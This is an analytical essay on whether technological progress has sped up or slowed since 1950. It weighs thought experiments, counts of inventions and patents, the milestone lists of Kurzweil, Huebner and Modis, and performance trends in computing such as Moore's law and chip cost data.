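Murphy makes the argument by imagining two people, one who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes to cars, aircraft, radio, television, electric cookers, radar and atomic bombs. To the second, mobile phones look like telephones without a cord and computers look like interactive televisions, though satellite navigation does seem like magic. Murphy thinks the first sleeper would obviously be more bewildered. He concludes that major breakthroughs have become less frequent and says, admitting that he exaggerates slightly, that there has been no major new invention since he was born in 1970.

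He applies his standard unevenly, though. He discounts the internet, mobile phones and satellite navigation because earlier versions existed before 1970. By that standard, cars and electric cookers would also be refinements, and the 1885 sleeper would have missed little too. Karl Benz built his first petrol car in 1885, Thomas Edison had been selling electricity in New York since 1882, and the telephone was nearly ten years old.

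The comparison still favours Murphy if inventions in both periods are dated by when they came into use. Almost no American home had electricity in 1885, and by 1950 nearly all of them did, along with a radio and usually a refrigerator. No change to the American home since 1950 has been as large. This is decent evidence that visible household technology changed faster before 1950 than after. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, factories and laboratories, which neither sleeper visits, and it doesn't show whether the pace rose or fell within the period since 1950.

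Wade Roush makes a similar point through one man's life in Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (2019). Charles Lindbergh dined with Orville Wright in 1927 and watched Apollo 11 take off in 1969 as Neil Armstrong's guest. Murphy calculates that in about 65 years, the greatest height a person could safely reach rose from tens of metres to the distance of the Moon, a ten-millionfold increase, or roughly tenfold per decade. At that rate, people would have been twice as far away as Pluto by 2015. Critics object to this sort of extrapolation in Kurzweil, but the example shows that a spectacular trend in an important technology can stop.

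The best-known time traveller on the other side of the debate comes from the blogger Tim Urban, who draws on Kurzweil's law. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he imagined bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present. Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, suggests that such a visitor might die of shock, and calls the amount of progress needed to kill him a "Die Progress Unit". To get the same reaction, the visitor would have to bring someone to 1750 from around 12,000 BC. The first unit therefore took more than 13,000 years and the second about 265.

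Urban and Murphy can both be right. Urban's comparison shows that change since 1750 has been far faster than before, which almost nobody disputes. But his 265 years include all of 1870 to 1970, which those who argue for stagnation regard as the peak of progress, so a visitor from 1750 would be just as astonished if progress had slowed by half in 1970.

### Counting revolutions

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, at first doubted the stagnation hypothesis but changed his mind while drawing up a timeline of major inventions in each area of industry. He divides technology into six areas: manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, information and medicine. In The Roots of Progress, he counts five revolutions between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, in electric power, oil and the internal combustion engine, electronic communication, industrial chemistry, and the germ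 theory of disease. Together they transformed all six areas. He counts one revolution since then, computing and digital communication. Computers have also improved the other areas, but he points out that earlier revolutions had similar side effects.

This argument is better than the living-room tests because it covers fields that people don't see at home and doesn't depend on belittling computing. Even if the digital revolution was as big as electrification, it was only one revolution, compared with five.

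The original count compared about a century with about fifty years. Crawford's later version corrects this by comparing 1975–2025 with 1875–1925, and the result is still five to one. But the count still has no rule for how broad a revolution is. Electric power and electronic communication count as two, although both came out of the same physics, while computers, the internet and mobile phones count as one. Splitting the digital revolution into three and merging the two electrical ones would make the result four to three.

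Crawford also holds the last fifty years to a high standard, writing that they ended no major disease in the way that earlier generations eliminated smallpox, malaria and polio. But the last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, within that period, and malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. In America, his main concern, all three diseases were gone by 1979.

Crawford also looks at American energy use per person, the one measure he offers that doesn't depend on anyone's list of inventions. It grew for well over a century and then levelled off around 1970. He accepts that better efficiency explains part of this, but doubts that it explains all of it, because efficiency was improving before 1970 too. That is plausible, but energy use is an awkward measure of technology. Mokyr cites an estimate that a worldwide switch to LED lighting would cut the power needed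 for lighting by 85%, which would look like decline on Crawford's measure.

### What hindsight does to the list

In all these comparisons, people weigh inventions of very different ages, which Mokyr argues is unfair to the newer ones. He writes that someone judging steam power in Britain in 1775 would have called it "nothing new", because steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for decades, and would have seen little effect so far. Steam and electricity both took many decades to reach most of their uses.

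One of Gordon's thought experiments shows how the importance people give an invention can change. According to the Bush Center, he asked audiences to choose between keeping everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, and keeping newer inventions, such as the iPhone and Facebook, but giving up running water and toilets. Audiences laughed because the answer seemed obvious.

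*Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited*, an essay on Gwern.net, asks a similar question about the internet as a whole, year by year. In 2000 its author would have chosen plumbing without hesitation, since life without the internet was much the same. By 2005 he was leaning towards the internet, and by 2010 he was sure he would choose it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who stayed with farming families in Yunnan, in south-west China, that had mobile phones and social media accounts but no toilets. Kelly says they could have afforded at least an outhouse but chose the phones.

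The internet gained this importance without anybody reinventing it. The table's entry for the Web would have looked modest in 2000 but would have been near the top by 2010. Gordon's version of the question is also biased against the present, because it compares only about ten years of inventions with running water and indoor toilets, which are among the most useful inventions of any period. That comparison shows how valuable plumbing is, but not how fast technology was improving in either period.

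Verdicts on recent technology can go out of date quickly. Roush's 2019 article listed five promising technologies as stuck at the prototype stage: self-driving cars, flying cars, augmented-reality glasses, gene therapy and nuclear fusion. Gene therapy had already been on sale in Europe since 2012 and in the United States since 2017, and driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix a year later. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, also from 2019, listed biometrics among technologies that had failed to come into wide use, though hundreds of millions of people unlocked their phones with a fingerprint. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, Crawford expected digital technology to level off and worried that the number of revolutions would fall from one to zero.

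Other errors run in the opposite direction. ITIF quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that the changes then under way were probably bigger than the industrial revolution. Henry Adams felt much the same in front of an electric dynamo in 1900. ITIF thinks this happens because people notice the few things around them that change quickly and ignore the many that don't. Hindsight can also make old inventions look worse. Leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer all looked like triumphs when they were new. Mokyr calls these delayed harms "bite-back" and thinks they mean that economists have overstated past progress.

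Comparing inventions at the same age reduces the age problem. American polio cases fell from more than 50,000 in 1952 to fewer than 200 a year about ten years after the vaccine arrived. Cheap solar power grew from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024. CRISPR led to its first approved treatment in 2023, ten years after laboratories took it up. Recombinant DNA took nine years to yield its first drug, human insulin, in 1982. Neither pair suggests a large change of pace.

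Another approach doesn't rely on human memory. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* reports a computer analysis of the text of more than 11 million US patents from 1969 to 2024. The analysis separates routine or redundant patents from "radical" ones, which are genuinely new, and "pioneering" ones, which introduce terms or concepts that others later adopt. Total patents grew exponentially, but radical and pioneering patents have levelled off since the early 2000s. In neural networks and machine learning, they surged between 2015 and 2019, then slowed.

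The slowdown in AI patents since 2019 deserves little weight. A patent counts as pioneering only if others later take up its ideas, so the newest patents have had the least chance to qualify, which is another form of the hindsight problem. The plateau since the early 2000s is harder to explain this way, because twenty years is long enough for most good ideas to spread. A plateau in yearly numbers means that the rate has stayed constant rather than declined, but under Kurzweil's law the number should have quadrupled.

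### Do small improvements count?

A list of inventions leaves out how a technology develops after it first succeeds, and critics of the stagnation thesis think most progress happens then. Mokyr repeats a half-serious calculation by the economist Brad DeLong that an iPhone built with the technology of 1957 would cost $150 trillion and need thirty times the world's electricity. No single invention accounts for that difference, which the table covers in a handful of entries.

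Human Progress points out that the British economy grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1760 and 1830, or 0.5% per person. The most important technological change in history therefore came from small yearly gains that compounded. Human Progress also argues for looking beyond rich countries. Around 60% of Indonesian households now have a refrigerator, and nearly everyone in India has access to electricity. Someone who fell asleep in Jakarta in 1950 and woke in 2015 would be far more bewildered than Murphy's American.

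These large gains in human welfare come mostly from old inventions reaching new people, so they are good evidence that technology is spreading but don't show that inventors are producing new technology faster. Small improvements likewise count towards acceleration only if they are becoming more frequent or larger, which a list of inventions can't show.

Mokyr bases his case for the future on better tools. In a VoxEU column, he answers the claim that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit by saying that science keeps building taller ladders. Better microscopes made the germ theory possible, and X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, revealed the structure of DNA forty years later. He considers DNA sequencers, powerful computers and searchable databases today's equivalents. He adds that each solution creates new problems, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics, so the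 demand for invention never runs out. This feedback resembles Kurzweil's and leaves open the same question of whether tools improve faster than the remaining inventions become harder to reach.

Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress*, a self-described speculative essay, offers another reason why a pause could be temporary. It suggests that progress is the sum of many S-curves rising at different speeds, and that progress seems to stall until the separate technologies become strong enough to reinforce one another. Some of the table's later entries fit this idea, since the long-range electric car needed the lithium-ion battery and the driverless taxi needed deep learning. But the jet airliner and the container ship also combined earlier inventions, so the pattern isn't new.

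### Why the 2020s entry is provisional

By this measure, the 2020s already have as strong a list of inventions as most of the earlier decades, with three years still to go. The Hudson Institute argues that the pandemic and the rise of AI have "largely refuted" the claim that American progress was coming to an end. That is reasonable as a statement about the 2020s, but a burst of invention now would not affect the claim that progress was slow between 1970 and 2020.

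AI is the hardest invention to enter in the table. It is listed as a language-model chatbot, dated 2022, but by September 2026 AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and dozens of other long-standing problems in mathematics. If these count as further uses of the same invention, the decade still has six entries, though one is now much more important. If a machine that can do original research counts as a separate invention, it is a seventh entry and arguably the most important since 1950. AI's effect might also show up mainly in other columns, as new drugs, materials and sources of energy, most of which don't exist yet.

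*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes another time-travel test, proposed by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He imagines sending a few weeks of news from 2026, rather than a person, back twenty years, and asks whether his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. His answer is "yes, absolutely". The test guards against the habit of dismissing each achievement as soon as it becomes familiar. But it measures surprise, which depends on what people expected, and the same news would have startled a sceptic in 2006 far more than a reader of Kurzweil. It also uses only the most dramatic headlines from one field.

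Aaronson himself says the change is very uneven. He doubts that anybody will need him to prove a theorem again, but he still unloads the dishwasher. A mathematician who had slept since 2006 would find the profession transformed, while Murphy's sleeper would notice very little change in the kitchen.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect a long delay before the second sleeper notices much. They accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4–5% more reasonable, which would still be very high for a rich country.

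Half of the table's 48 inventions went from demonstration to lasting use in three years or less, but seven took ten years or more, including the mobile phone, the smartphone and gene therapy. These figures understate the delay, because they leave out inventions that have been demonstrated but are not yet in lasting use. Some inventions that laboratories demonstrated in 2025 and 2026 will therefore join the table only in the 2030s, and the decade they are assigned to will again depend on the dating rule.

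## Counting milestones in published lists

In published lists, unlike the table of 48 inventions, the number of entries varies by decade, so several authors have tried to use them to estimate the pace of change, with conflicting results. Kurzweil finds acceleration over billions of years. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, finds that innovation peaked in 1873. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks change is at its peak about now.

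### Kurzweil's straight line

If the milestones in a dated list are equally important, shorter gaps between them mean faster change. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of turning points in the history of life and technology, and plotted the length of each gap against how long ago it began, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

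Modis had collected the lists for his own research. As Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains, they held 302 entries, which he merged into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. These are the last six:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
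| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Electricity, radio, cars, aircraft | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Transistor, structure of DNA, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

The earlier milestones follow the same pattern. From the Big Bang onwards, every gap except the last is between about a third and three-quarters of the milestone's age, averaging just over half. When the gap is a roughly fixed share of the age, the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

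### How a fading memory draws the same line

Someone compiling a list of milestones can produce this line even if history did not accelerate. Suppose one important event happens every ten years. The compiler knows recent history in detail and older history only in outline, so they keep one event from each stretch of time, and each stretch is twice as long as the one after it.

| Age of the event kept (years) | Events that happened in that stretch | Events kept | Gap to the next event kept (years) |
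|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 64 | 1 | 640 |
| 640 | 32 | 1 | 320 |
| 320 | 16 | 1 | 160 |
| 160 | 8 | 1 | 80 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Every gap is half the age, so the points lie on a straight line. Someone who took this list at face value would conclude that milestones had become 64 times more frequent, although the true pace never changed.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed turning points over 40,000 years, in which each interval is half as long as the one before and the sequence converges around 2040. He warned readers not to trust the list too much, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see 2040. He also suggested that people and their history books may give equal space to ever longer periods as they look further back, which is the rule behind the table above.

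In his best illustration, an imaginary historian in 1525 notices that Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation started about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the dates would converge on about 1540.

### Do independent lists rule this out?

Kurzweil used fifteen lists to answer critics who thought he had picked events to fit his theory. If many separately compiled lists follow the same line, one person's taste can't explain it.

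Modis writes that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. He added the dates to one of the others himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He says the twelve independent lists heavily influenced both. Another weak source was a biology professor's class assignment, posted online. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates, and most of the others covered only their compilers' specialities.

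The way Modis merged the entries also pushes the result towards a straight line. He grouped them into time buckets that are wider for earlier periods, and treated each cluster as one milestone. Two events a century apart can share a bucket in antiquity but not in the 20th century, so merging tends to lengthen the gaps between older milestones.

Better evidence comes from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's work. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) compared the two lists and found no sources in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists, and only one milestone, the origin of life, has nearly the same name and date in both lists. Yet the two sets of dates trace almost the same curve. Korotayev had doubted many of the milestones and their dates, and he took the method seriously only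 after seeing this match.

This rules out personal taste as the whole explanation, but not fading memory, because combining lists cancels errors that differ between compilers but not a bias they share. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporaries. Panov and Modis also looked back from around 2000. They disagree about the events but agree on the spacing, as one would expect if the spacing comes from how people summarise the past. Real acceleration could also produce this agreement if each period offered several events that could serve as its milestone.

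Comparing lists from different centuries could show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of fading memory. If it is real, old and new lists should converge on the same date, whereas if memory is the cause, later lists should converge on later dates. Schmidhuber's historian is only a thought experiment, so a proper test would need real chronicles.

Some of the long-run acceleration is surely real. Stone Age people are unlikely to have made inventions as important as the steam engine every century or two without leaving any trace. It is unclear how much of the rest of the apparent acceleration arises because recent inventions are better remembered, especially over a period as short as the one since 1950.

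### A hyperbola, not an exponential

Even at face value, the straight line doesn't show the exponential growth that Kurzweil claims. If each gap is a fixed share of the time remaining before some date T, the rate of milestones is one divided by the gap:

rate = C / (T − t)

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at T. Korotayev fitted this kind of curve to both lists. For Modis's milestones, the best fit is

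rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

in milestones per year, which means that each gap takes up about half the time left before 2029. In 1829 the formula gives about one milestone per century. Panov's list gives nearly the same equation, with infinity in 2027. Both curves account for 99.9% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The gaps range from decades to billions of years, so a prediction could be wrong by a factor of two and still look close.

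A ten-year doubling would make the gaps between milestones a thousand times longer for every century one goes back. The gap after the transistor was 45 years, so the gap after the steam engine should have been about seven million years, but in Modis's list it is 123 years. Kurzweil says that the doubling time used to be longer, so the chart is compatible with his general idea, but it does not support the ten-year figure.

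The hyperbola also implies much less acceleration since 1950 than Kurzweil claims. According to Korotayev's formula, milestones should have occurred roughly every 36 years in the mid-1950s and every seven years in the mid-2010s. The rate would therefore have risen about fivefold in 60 years, whereas doubling every ten years would have raised it 64-fold.

Korotayev expects technology to depart from its curve rather than become infinite, just as world population departed from a similar curve that pointed to infinity in November 2026. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. Panov's own calculation, which used a different technique, put the singularity in 2004.

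### Huebner's peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) counted events instead of measuring the gaps between them. He used a single chronology, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 7,198 events since 1453. He divided the number of events each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation. It rose until the 19th century and fell throughout the 20th.

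To these yearly figures he fitted a bell curve, adjusted so that it becomes taller and narrower as population grows:

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp(−k₃ · [P^k₂ · (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The fitted constants are k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. The curve peaks in 1873. Multiplying it by population and adding up all the years, past and future, gives a finite total that Huebner calls the economic limit of technology. He estimated that humanity had reached 85% of it in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

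Huebner's limit comes from fitting a bell curve, which has a finite total and so implies a limit whether or not one exists. His curve leaves room for only about 1,300 further important developments.

Most of the decline comes from dividing by population, which nearly quadrupled during the 20th century. The table below uses Huebner's formula and ordinary population estimates to undo the division:

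| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

The number of events rises by about 40% between 1900 and 2000, while the rate per person falls by more than 60%. Huebner himself notes that the 20th century had more innovations in total than the 19th. Even the drop after 1980 may come more from the curve than from the data. *Entering a dark age of innovation*, a New Scientist article (Adler, 2005), gives the current rate as seven events per billion people, or about 45 a year, which is above the curve's highest point.

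Dividing the number of milestones by population measures how inventive the average person is. But billions of people can use the same invention, so how much change they experience depends on the total number of inventions. The number of people it takes to produce an invention measures effort, and it could rise even while technology as a whole speeds up.

The undivided count also contradicts Kurzweil. It grew by about a third between 1950 and 2005, whereas doubling every ten years would have multiplied it by about 45. Older events are more easily forgotten, which should have inflated the recent numbers, so the small rise is stronger evidence against him. But a book has limited space, so compilers with more events to choose from may raise their standards, which would keep the yearly count fairly level even if innovation were accelerating.

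### The replies to Huebner

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the lists behind Kurzweil's own chart. Huebner's series also correlates with data from another book, Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a survey of great figures and events in the arts and sciences. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites Woodley's finding of a 0.865 correlation between the two. But Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it can't confirm a decline after that.

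John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argued that innovation was no longer visible. Much of the progress in a modern car lies in the computing used in its design, manufacture and supply chain, and no chronicler lists those steps. Huebner replied that a development historians of technology don't notice is probably minor. Smart is right that lists miss small improvements, but the existence of those improvements doesn't by itself show acceleration.

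Huebner thinks his method overstates recent innovation because the recent entries include more minor improvements. He cites the space shuttle, which accounts for 37 separate events between 1981 and 2003. Those are only about 4% of the events in those years, so removing them would barely change the trend.

Modis accepted that growth must eventually slow, but he did not accept that innovation was about to end. In his published reply in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005), he treats the issue as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. He told Adler that the rate of change was at its peak, with as much change still to come as had already happened.

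### What happened to the patent curve

Huebner checked his result against US patents, which don't depend on a historian's judgement. He divided the number granted to US residents each year by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916 at just under 400 per million people, then declined, and he thought the trend looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

The patent rate recovered instead of following the second half of the bell curve. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of the peak by 1999. Smart added newer data and got 95%. Rantanen (2021) counts 356,640 patents granted in 2020, including those to foreigners. US residents receive a little under half of US patents, so their rate in 2020 was about 500 per million people, roughly a quarter above the old peak. Rantanen expected about 335,000 grants in 2021, which would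 still put the rate above the 1916 level.

The recovery refutes Huebner's curve, but it doesn't prove that invention recovered, since patent law changed and the average patent may have become less important. The raw number of patents also grew too slowly to double every ten years. In *The Rise of American Ingenuity*, the trend line for US patents since 1880 rises by about 1.5% a year, doubling every 46 years. At that rate the 2010s would have had two and a half times as many patents as the 1950s.

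### Did 2024 bring a dark age?

Huebner's most famous forecast was that in 2024 the rate of innovation would fall below three events per billion people, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages. He told Adler that he wasn't predicting a return to the Dark Ages, since a much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total. He wrote in his paper that the exact date isn't the point.

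With 8.1 billion people, the threshold comes to about 24 important events in 2024. To score the forecast properly, someone would have to extend Bunch and Hellemans's 2004 chronology by the same standards. A rough check is possible because those standards are broad enough to include individual shuttle flights. In 2024 a private company landed a spacecraft on the Moon for the first time, a Chinese probe brought back the first samples from its far side, and SpaceX caught a returning rocket booster in mid-air. Surgeons transplanted a pig's kidney into a living patient, biologists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, and a twice-yearly injection prevented HIV in every woman who received it in a large trial. Physicists used a laser to excite the nucleus of a thorium atom, a step towards nuclear clocks, and an AI system reached silver-medal standard on the problems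 of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Finding another sixteen events would not be hard, so the forecast was probably wrong. The check favours the recent past, since some of these events will look minor in fifty years. But if Huebner's curve were right, the yearly total would have halved since 2005, and there is no sign of that.

Huebner thought the decline might reflect the limits of the human brain instead of the limits of technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate again.

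### Modis's complexity curve

Modis, like Kurzweil, works with gaps. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that his milestones are all equally important, which gives

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap in years. Setting I to 1, the cluster around 1951 that includes the transistor added 1/44, or 0.023, because the internet followed 44 years later. The internet added 1/28, or 0.036, because Modis dates the arrival of AI to 2023. "Complexity" is therefore just another name for the frequency of milestones, and nothing about the technologies themselves enters the calculation except their dates.

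He then numbers the milestones and fits a logistic life cycle, the bell-shaped curve that shows how fast a logistic curve is rising at each point:

f′(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone's number, M sets the total complexity, α sets the steepness, and x₀ sets the position of the peak. Using milestone numbers instead of years lets him fit 700,000 years on one axis.

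Modis first applied this method in 2002 and compared the bell curve with an exponential in which each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the one before. That exponential is also a function of milestone number, so it is hyperbolic in calendar time. In the 2012 version, it predicted a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020) that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared.

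The table below compares this with other forecasts. The first row gives the forecast if the pace of progress doubles every ten years and each milestone represents as much progress as occurred from 1950 to 1995. The second row uses Korotayev's formula from 1995 onwards.

| Basis of the forecast | Milestones expected after the internet (1995) |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's ten-year doubling | 2005, 2010, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2023 and two more by the end of 2026 |
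| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2027 |
| Modis's exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Modis's logistic life cycle | 2033, 2078 |
| What Modis counts | 2023 |

The logistic forecast came closest, though AI arrived ten years early. After adding AI as a milestone, Modis expects the next one around 2050 to 2052 and the one after between 2085 and 2092. He concludes that complexity is at its maximum and will soon decline.

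### How much the result depends on a few judgements

The decline hasn't appeared in the data yet. Modis's gaps since the Renaissance are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, each shorter than the one before. They are shrinking more slowly than they used to, which is why a bell curve fits better than an exponential. But the earlier milestones lie on the part of the bell curve that looks exponential, and Modis says the six most recent largely determine the forecast. Those six provide only the five gaps above, and only the last two gaps began after 1950.

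With so few gaps, the equal-importance assumption can decide the result. If the internet was half as important as the transistor, DNA and nuclear energy together, it added less complexity than they did, and the decline began in 1995. If it was twice as important, complexity tripled, and there is no sign of a peak. Modis justifies the assumption by saying that all his milestones are of the "utmost" importance, but such milestones could still differ in importance by a factor of two or more.

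Grouping inventions has a similar effect. Modis's milestone for the years around 1900 combines 19 entries, including electricity, the telephone, cars, aircraft and the First World War. Counting electric power, cars and aircraft separately would produce gaps shorter than 28 years and could move the peak back to that period. The choice of sources was also fairly informal. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 entries, which Modis checked and edited, and he and a colleague supplied another 25.

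Modis takes the fading-memory objection seriously, and in 2012 he raised the possibility that there was no acceleration at all. He now answers that nobody forgets the most important milestones, especially within the few centuries that determine the fit. That is probably true of printing or the steam engine, but people can remember old inventions and still lump them together.

The date of the peak is another reason for doubt. His original analysis put it in the mid-1990s, and the newer fit puts it around 2016, three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI. The peak moved forward by about twenty years in the two decades between the studies, so each study placed it close to the time it was written.

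The result also depends on what counts as a milestone. A supporter of the hyperbola could match its first three dates with deep learning in 2012, the mRNA vaccine in 2020 and the worldwide spread of AI chatbots shortly before 2024. Modis counts only AI. If machines that can do original research counted as a separate milestone in 2026, the gap after 2023 would be three years instead of about 27, and AI would have added roughly nine times as much complexity as his curve allows.

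## Tracking how fast single technologies improve

Counting milestones requires judging how important each one is. Measuring the performance of a single technology avoids this, because a computer that does twice as many calculations per second is twice as fast. But each measure covers only one technology, and often only one aspect of it.

### Measuring a doubling time

The first step in tracking a technology's improvement is to choose a measure of what users want from it, such as calculations per second per dollar. The measure has to make sense for every technical approach used in the period. A mechanical calculator has no clock speed, for example, but its calculations per second per dollar can still be measured.

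The next step is to keep only the records, meaning the data points that beat everything before them, and to plot them on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line. If performance rises from y₁ to y₂ between the dates t₁ and t₂, the average doubling time is

(t₂ − t₁) · ln 2 / ln(y₂ / y₁)

A technology that improves from 100 to 800 in six years has doubled three times, or once every two years. If it reaches 6,400 in the next three years, its doubling time has fallen to one year, which means its growth rate has risen.

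Moore's law describes how fast the number of components on a chip grows. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, and NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip, had 80 billion in 2022. The doubling time was almost exactly two years both before and after 2000. This supports Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially, but not his claim that their growth rate rises. The H100 is also nearly four times the size of the Pentium 4, so part of the later gain came from making chips bigger. Keeping up the pace also took more and more researchers, which a performance curve doesn't show.

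### Information technology since the 19th century

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the best statistical support for Kurzweil. It uses one measure of technical performance and one of performance per dollar for each of three tasks, which are storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. Five of the resulting six series reach back to the 19th century. The calculating machines range from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, and the storage devices from punch cards to optical disks.

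After removing everything except the records, they fitted this curve to each series:

ln y(t) = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here y is performance, t is the year, α and β set the position and slope, ε is random error, and λ determines the curve's shape. The curve becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero, while growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if λ is negative. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. A λ of −0.05, for example, would shorten the doubling time by about four months per decade.

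λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the test rejected the plain exponential in all of them. The test also allowed for correlation between errors in nearby years, which a simple straight-line fit ignores.

Nagy and colleagues then tried two other curves. One was Kurzweil's double exponential. The other was a two-piece exponential, in which growth changes once from one constant rate to another. They compared the curves by the Bayesian information criterion:

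BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood, which is higher the better the curve fits, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter raises the score, so flexibility alone doesn't give a curve the best score. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to tell which curve was best.

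The three curves are similar over the period the data cover but diverge greatly after it. Only the two-piece exponential settles at a constant growth rate.

These results are good evidence that information technology improved faster in the late 20th century than in the 19th, but much weaker evidence that its improvement kept speeding up after 1950. The plain exponential would have failed in the same way if growth had been slow until the Second World War, then jumped once to a faster, constant rate. The economist William Nordhaus found a major break of this kind in computing around the war. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), growth in computing per dollar before the 1940s was small and hard to measure. One data set shows a tenfold improvement every 20 years, while Nordhaus's shows a decline.

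The data came from a collection published in 2006, and Kurzweil fitted his own curve at about the same time, so only later data can show whether the acceleration lasted.

### Checking Kurzweil's formula against 2025

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix also gives a formula for computing power:

S = 10^(6.00 · (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula is a double exponential, and its doubling time shrinks steadily:

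| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain can perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

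The research institute Epoch AI has estimated the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, it grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so even the fastest plausible pace is much slower than the doubling every 0.9 years that Kurzweil's formula implies. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of about eight under the formula.

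Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But the rate was the same over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, which reached the market in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

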